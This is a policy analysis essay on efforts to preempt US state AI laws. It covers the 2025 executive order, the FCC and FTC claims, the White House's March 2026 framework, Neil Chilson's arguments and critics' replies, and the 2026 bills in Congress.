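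States have won a similar case. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department had acted unlawfully by requiring grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. An appeals court could still reverse the ruling.

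A BEAD case would be harder for the states. The program's statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which removes one of the three grounds. It also requires courts to uphold those decisions in suits brought under the statute unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that they aren't suing "under" the statute when they claim NTIA exceeded its powers, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. The administration's strongest defence is therefore that courts can barely review the condition, whether or not Congress authorised it. Bullock gives states "at least a decent chance", but warns that years of delay could deter some of them even if they would eventually win.

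The condition can't apply until the Commerce Department publishes its list of onerous laws, which it hadn't done by 29 April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

Chilson suspects that the order's other funding clause, on discretionary grants, doesn't affect "a massive amount of money". But Bullock estimates that federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year and that more than a quarter of that is discretionary. He expects most of the discretionary money to be safe, since Congress never anticipated that agencies would use these programs to discourage AI laws. That will depend on the program, though, because some statutes give agencies so much discretion that they might refuse a grant for almost any reason.

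### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC has the weakest claim to authority. Chilson has "questions about the FCC's legal authority" to set a disclosure standard for AI models. The Communications Act gives the agency power over telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to claim large new powers under old statutes. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act could reach AI. But Bullock reports that even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, concluded after studying the precedents that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed.

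Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC authority over AI companies that deceive their customers. The dispute is over whether state AI laws conflict with Section 5 and are therefore preempted. Chilson sees complications in the theory that they are. A false statement violates Section 5 only if it is material, meaning that customers would have acted differently had they known the truth, so he asks whether preemption would also be limited to material falsehoods. He also asks how the theory would affect other state rules that arguably require companies to distort the truth, such as California's cancer warnings.

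The FTC (2026) proposed its policy statement in July, almost four months late, by a 2–0 vote. The FTC said that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then, Colorado had replaced the law. Bullock had already disputed that the original law required false output, again because it prohibited only "unlawful" discrimination.

The FTC's proposal weakens the claim of direct conflict. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they asked for. A company that did so could comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC's policy. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, which Congress wrote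 to protect consumers, not to make AI rules uniform.

A policy statement also can't preempt state law on its own. Chilson guesses that companies would cite it in court when defending themselves against state laws, a more modest use than the order suggests. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, warned in March that under the order, states would still be expected to give way to the statement. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5 and would make the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but it too urged the agency to be restrained about its powers.

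## The federal law Chilson wants from Congress

In *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, Chilson calls the order "a bridge to legislation, not a substitute for it".

A federal statute would bind the states directly. A company facing a preempted state law could cite the statute in court without showing that the state law was unconstitutional or waiting for the Justice Department to sue. A statute would also be harder to undo. Any later president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order in January 2025, but repealing a statute takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Trump's stopgap order has no expiry date, so if Congress never legislates, the order will last until a president revokes it.

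### The White House's "term sheet"

On 20 March 2026 the administration published the recommendation that section 8 of the order called for. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list of requests to Congress, with no bill text. Six of its seven parts cover children, communities and energy costs, copyright, free speech, innovation, and jobs.

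The seventh part asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. They would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, and their rules for how state governments use AI.

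These exemptions are narrower than the ones Trump had promised. The order's exemptions never limited the lawsuits, but in the Federal Register text they require the recommendation to exempt "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, which would include a law written specifically for chatbots. The framework instead protects "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Washington's companion chatbot law applies only to AI, so Congress could follow the framework and still preempt that law if Congress considered the burden undue. The data center exemption is also narrower and covers only zoning.

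Chilson welcomed the framework on 8 April in Tech Policy Press. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compares the document, which critics had dismissed as empty, to a term sheet, the outline of demands that parties to a business deal exchange before drafting a contract. He argues that each section takes a position in a debate already under way in Congress. For example, the section on children relates to the Kids Online Safety Act, and the section on intellectual property to the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of a person's voice or likeness.

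Chilson therefore describes the framework as something to bargain over, and the order as a bridge. He wants the order to put pressure on Congress, and writes that it succeeds if it forces the debate into "concrete legal, institutional, and political tradeoffs". But he doesn't suggest in either piece that Trump should give up the lawsuits or the funding conditions in exchange for votes.

A deal also has to offer Democrats something, since Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* argues that the framework offers "remarkably little" in return for the regulatory authority states would give up, because it would place obligations on AI developers only on child safety. This slightly understates the offer, since the White House also asks Congress to consider a federal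 right against unauthorised AI replicas. But the framework contains no substitute for California's safety disclosures or Colorado's rules on discrimination. Chilson replies that critics who see only preemption ignore six of the seven sections. Much of what those sections propose is government activity, such as job training, grants and faster permits, which doesn't replace a legal duty on a company.

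### What carries over from the moratorium

In December Chilson wrote that the order's exemptions confirmed what supporters of the moratorium had said about preserving a role for states. He continued to support a pause after the Senate voted 99–1 against it. In January 2026 he and representatives of some forty other groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Like the moratorium, this plan would block state laws first and leave Congress to write its own rules later. The March framework would do both in one law and puts no time limit on preemption. Chilson endorsed the two approaches within three months of each other, and his April article doesn't discuss the difference.

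The difference matters if Congress stalls, because the letter's plan would leave the preempted state rules without a federal replacement for as long as the pause lasted. The letter says in response that "existing laws and federal agencies continue to apply", so the plan depends heavily on how much those laws can do.

### Whether generally applicable laws are enough

The framework would leave state fraud laws in force. These laws forbid lying to people to get their money, whatever tool the liar uses. If a caller clones a woman's voice with AI to trick her father into sending money, they apply just as they would if the caller had imitated her voice without AI.

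California's SB 53 differs because its publication and reporting duties apply only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a court would probably not consider it generally applicable. Fraud and negligence laws wouldn't replace those duties, because they mostly provide a remedy after someone has been hurt and don't require a company to publish its safety plans beforehand. Chilson's premise is sound for familiar wrongs with an identifiable wrongdoer, but much weaker for laws meant to give early warning.

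Many laws fall between these two. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans copying a performer's voice by any technological means, but the legislature passed it because of AI. According to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025), Cruz insisted in June 2025 that the moratorium did not affect the act "in any way". Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. Just Security points out that the text of these audit laws is specific to AI, but the ban on discrimination behind them is general, and the framework doesn't specify which a court should look at. The Institute for Law & AI found no cases that help much with such questions and expects courts to reach different conclusions.

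Supporters of preemption also think states could get around the boundary. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* predicted that states would "contort" the exemption to pass laws that regulate AI without mentioning it.

Chilson was more confident when he defended the Cruz–Blackburn wording to Reason. The framework partly addresses Arnold and Bullock's objection to that wording's test of "undue or disproportionate burden". It uses undue burden to decide which AI laws Congress should preempt, and general laws no longer have to pass the test to be exempt.

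But the White House doesn't define "undue burden." Just Security traces the phrase to the Pike test under the dormant Commerce Clause. Unlike that test, the framework looks at burdens on AI and doesn't weigh them against local benefits, so a state law could survive a constitutional challenge and still be preempted for slowing AI adoption.

Plaintiffs have sued chatbot developers over suicides and violence under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and these cases will show how far general laws reach. The developers answer, according to Just Security, that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who turn to it for therapy. Chilson's premise will look much stronger if judges reject those defences. If judges accept them, a legislature would normally respond by passing a law that gives chatbot developers such a duty. That law would single out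 AI and so lose the exemption, which means preemption could stop states from filling gaps in the general laws its supporters rely on.

### Immunity or consistency

Some critics say preemption would give AI companies immunity, and compare it to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Chilson calls this comparison "exactly backward". He says Section 230 was tort reform that cut back existing claims, while the framework would stop state legislatures from creating new claims and duties that target developers for harm done by others. He fears such laws would "redirect enforcement away from bad actors and toward deep pockets". Because ordinary tort law would still apply to AI companies, he sees consistency as the purpose of preemption.

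The framework's text draws the line less clearly than Chilson does. Its ban on penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct isn't limited to new laws or to laws about AI. In the voice-cloning case, the father could still sue the caller. He might also sue the developer for negligently releasing a cloning tool without safeguards. The framework preserves the general law behind that claim, but its ban may block the claim because the developer would have to pay for a stranger's fraud.

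Just Security reads the ban as overriding the long-standing principle that manufacturers are liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. A court could avoid that result by interpreting "penalize" to cover fines but not damages in a private suit. Chilson's reading is possible, but Congress would have to write it into the bill. Otherwise the law would, like Section 230, protect a company from liability for what its users do, which is what worries the critics.

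### One market or fifty

Chilson writes that preemption will decide "whether America has one AI market or fifty". He gives two reasons for wanting one market, though they are in tension with each other. The first is that no company could build AI products that comply with fifty legal regimes at once. The second is that if California, Colorado and North Carolina impose different obligations on the most advanced developers, the strictest state's rules could become the national standard.

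Complying with every state's law is impossible only when obeying one means breaking another, not when a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest. Chilson's article gives no example of such a conflict. Only California and New York regulated advanced models by July 2026, so for those models, at least, "fifty" describes a possible future more accurately than the present.

He is more persuasive when he argues that letting the strictest state set the standard is undemocratic. Voters in Texas have no say in a California law that changes the models they use. Bullock, who opposes sweeping preemption, agrees that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of advanced AI development.

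The evidence on compliance costs is thin. The letter Chilson signed warns that large firms may absorb the cost of inconsistent state laws while start-ups cannot, but it gives no figures. Thierer, the moratorium's original proponent, made a similar argument in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. He cited an article by Will Rinehart on the "hidden price tag" of a California AI bill, and argued that heavy regulation had devastated Europe's digital economy. But rules can be both heavy and uniform, so Europe's experience is more relevant to how strict regulation should be than to how many regulators there are.

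Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burdens on developers or deployers. Colorado's AI Act had not yet taken effect, and the state replaced it before anyone could measure its costs. The worry about start-ups applies more to that act than to SB 53, because the act covered any developer of high-risk systems doing business in Colorado, while few start-ups build the most advanced models. Bullock considers concerns about overregulation legitimate but speculative. He also concedes that bad early rules can become entrenched, which is a reason not to wait for proof of damage.

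Critics answer that states are acting because Congress hasn't. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, an article from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, says states are "standing in the gap" and mentions a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* says Congress "has done almost nothing" about the public's concerns.

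That explains why states legislate, but it doesn't show that their laws will fit together. Chilson also wants Congress to act, so much of this dispute is about whether federal rules should come before or after the end of state ones. Bullock's history supports setting federal policy first. Governments had been regulating air travel for decades when Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" in 1978. Congress also left most state aviation law in place, including law on airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. Bullock would have Congress preempt only the kinds of state law for which it has settled a federal policy. A federal transparency rule for advanced models could then displace parts of SB 53 without affecting state laws on self-driving cars.

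### The bills in Congress

In 2026, members of both parties began to offer federal rules in return for preemption. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought the bill as written would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad. He also saw a marked change in the administration's attitude since April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

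On 23 July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the same framework, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill would require transparency, independent evaluation and prompt reporting of serious safety incidents. The requirements would depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

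Senate negotiators were considering stronger measures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited Reuters reporting on talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

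The framework that Chilson called Trump's term sheet includes neither the duty nor the power to block releases. It called for a "minimally burdensome" standard and no new federal rulemaking body. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, had argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, and the Senate draft suggests how much the White House might have to concede. Chilson's April article came before all three proposals and doesn't discuss federal safety duties for advanced models, so his praise for the framework doesn't show that he would accept them in exchange for preemption.

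The senators had published no text by 14 September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session to consider AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". By 28 September, the Senate was entering its last week in session before the elections, and the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).
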